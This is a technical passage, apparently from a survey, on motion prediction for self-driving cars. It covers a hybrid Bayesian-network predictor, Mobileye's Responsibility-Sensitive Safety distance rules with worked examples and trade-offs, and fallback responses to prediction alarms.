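The physics-guided networks leave the driver's intention to the learned part. *Learning-enabled multi-modal motion prediction in urban environments* (Trentin, Ma and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a dynamic Bayesian network to infer which route each driver is following and whether the driver intends to stop or go. A second component divides positions and speeds into small intervals and calculates how likely a vehicle is to be in each one over the next 4 seconds.

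In the original system, hand-written rules determined how likely each acceleration was. Trentin and colleagues replaced them with a small neural network that predicts each vehicle's acceleration from the last 4 seconds. Its inputs include the curvature of the route, the vehicle ahead, the two most relevant vehicles at the next intersection, and who has priority there.

The average position error fell in all four test scenes, for example from 1.96 m to 1.43 m at a roundabout. At one T-junction, the error after 4 seconds rose slightly, from 3.73 m to 3.75 m. Computing time fell from 3–6 seconds to about 1 second, which is still slow for a moving car.

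The test is small, with 47 vehicles in the four scenes, which last 98 seconds in total. At least one scene also comes from a dataset that the researchers used for training, so the results don't show how the system performs in unfamiliar traffic. The combination lets the model adapt to how fast a particular driver accelerates, while an engineer can still inspect the inferred intentions. But the possible routes come from the map, and the learned part can't add a route that the map is missing.

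### Worst-case rules

A safety rule can limit the harm from a wrong forecast by specifying what the ego vehicle must be prepared for. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed such rules in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* and called them Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They argue that test driving alone can't establish safety, because to show that a car causes at most one death per billion hours, a company would have to drive it about 30 billion miles and start again after every change to the planning software.

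For following another car, RSS assumes that the car ahead may brake suddenly, but no harder than b_max. The ego vehicle may accelerate by up to a_max during its response time ρ, and then brakes at b_min or more. If v_r is the speed of the ego vehicle and v_f that of the car ahead, the safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a_max ρ² + (v_r + a_max ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The first three terms give the distance the ego vehicle needs to stop, and the last gives the distance the car ahead covers while stopping. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, ρ is 0.5 s, a_max is 2 m/s², b_min is 5 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s², then

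d = 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 ≈ 29 m

Whenever the gap is smaller than d, the ego vehicle must brake at b_min or more once the response time has passed, until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car ahead, provided the car ahead never brakes harder than b_max or drives backward. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the general aim of RSS as having rules that guarantee collision avoidance as a mathematical theorem. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program for constructing and checking proofs, to confirm the result for movement along a lane.

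The rule doesn't depend on recognizing a cut-in early. In the earlier example, the cars travel at 15 and 10 m/s with a gap of 20 m. The values above give a safe distance of 27 m, which is more than the gap, so the ego vehicle has to brake at 5 m/s² or more after half a second. This avoids a collision if the other car keeps its speed, but an early forecast would have allowed braking at 0.6 m/s². Prediction still helps to keep the ride smooth and avoid dangerous situations.

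The main objection is that the limits are hand-written assumptions about drivers, much like the weights in a cost function. For two cars at 20 m/s, the required gap depends heavily on b_max.

| Hardest braking assumed for the car ahead | Required gap (m) | Gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 21 | 1.1 |
| 8 m/s² | 29 | 1.5 |
| 12 m/s² | 38 | 1.9 |
| No limit | 54 | 2.7 |

Assuming a low limit on how hard the car ahead can brake keeps traffic moving, but the proof no longer applies if that car brakes harder. A car that hits a stationary truck stops faster than any brakes allow. A high limit covers more cases but makes the ego vehicle leave a larger gap. In dense traffic, other drivers will keep moving into that gap, forcing the ego vehicle to slow down again. With no limit, it has to treat every car ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want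 regulators to help choose the values, which can differ for wet or icy roads.

RSS has a separate formula for cars that approach each other in the same lane. The formula assumes that both drivers brake, which a wrong-way driver who hasn't noticed the mistake may not do. RSS can handle new arrangements of cars without training data, but its guarantee depends on other drivers behaving within predefined limits.

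### What to do after an alarm

A warning makes the car safer only if the planner has a good response to it. Guo and colleagues propose handing control to a human driver, but a robotaxi may have no one at the wheel. Braking hard can also cause a rear-end collision, particularly after a false alarm.

The system could switch to a simpler predictor. The physics-guided study tested one such method, Adaptive Prediction Ensemble, which chooses between a neural network and a constant-velocity forecast. It had the largest errors of all the methods, averaging 3.66 m on nuScenes. The study suggests that the ensemble often chose badly in unfamiliar cities, and that a constant-velocity forecast is a poor substitute when the road curves. But judging by the reported scores, the ensemble offered only one path per case, while the error measure uses the best of up to six, so the comparison exaggerates its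 weakness.

The car could also apply a stricter worst-case rule during an alarm. In the example at 20 m/s, raising b_max from 8 to 12 m/s² would lengthen the gap by about 8 m, and the car could drive less cautiously the rest of the time. Guo and Su leave connecting their alarm to the planner for future work, so their tests measure how quickly an alarm comes but not whether it would prevent a crash.
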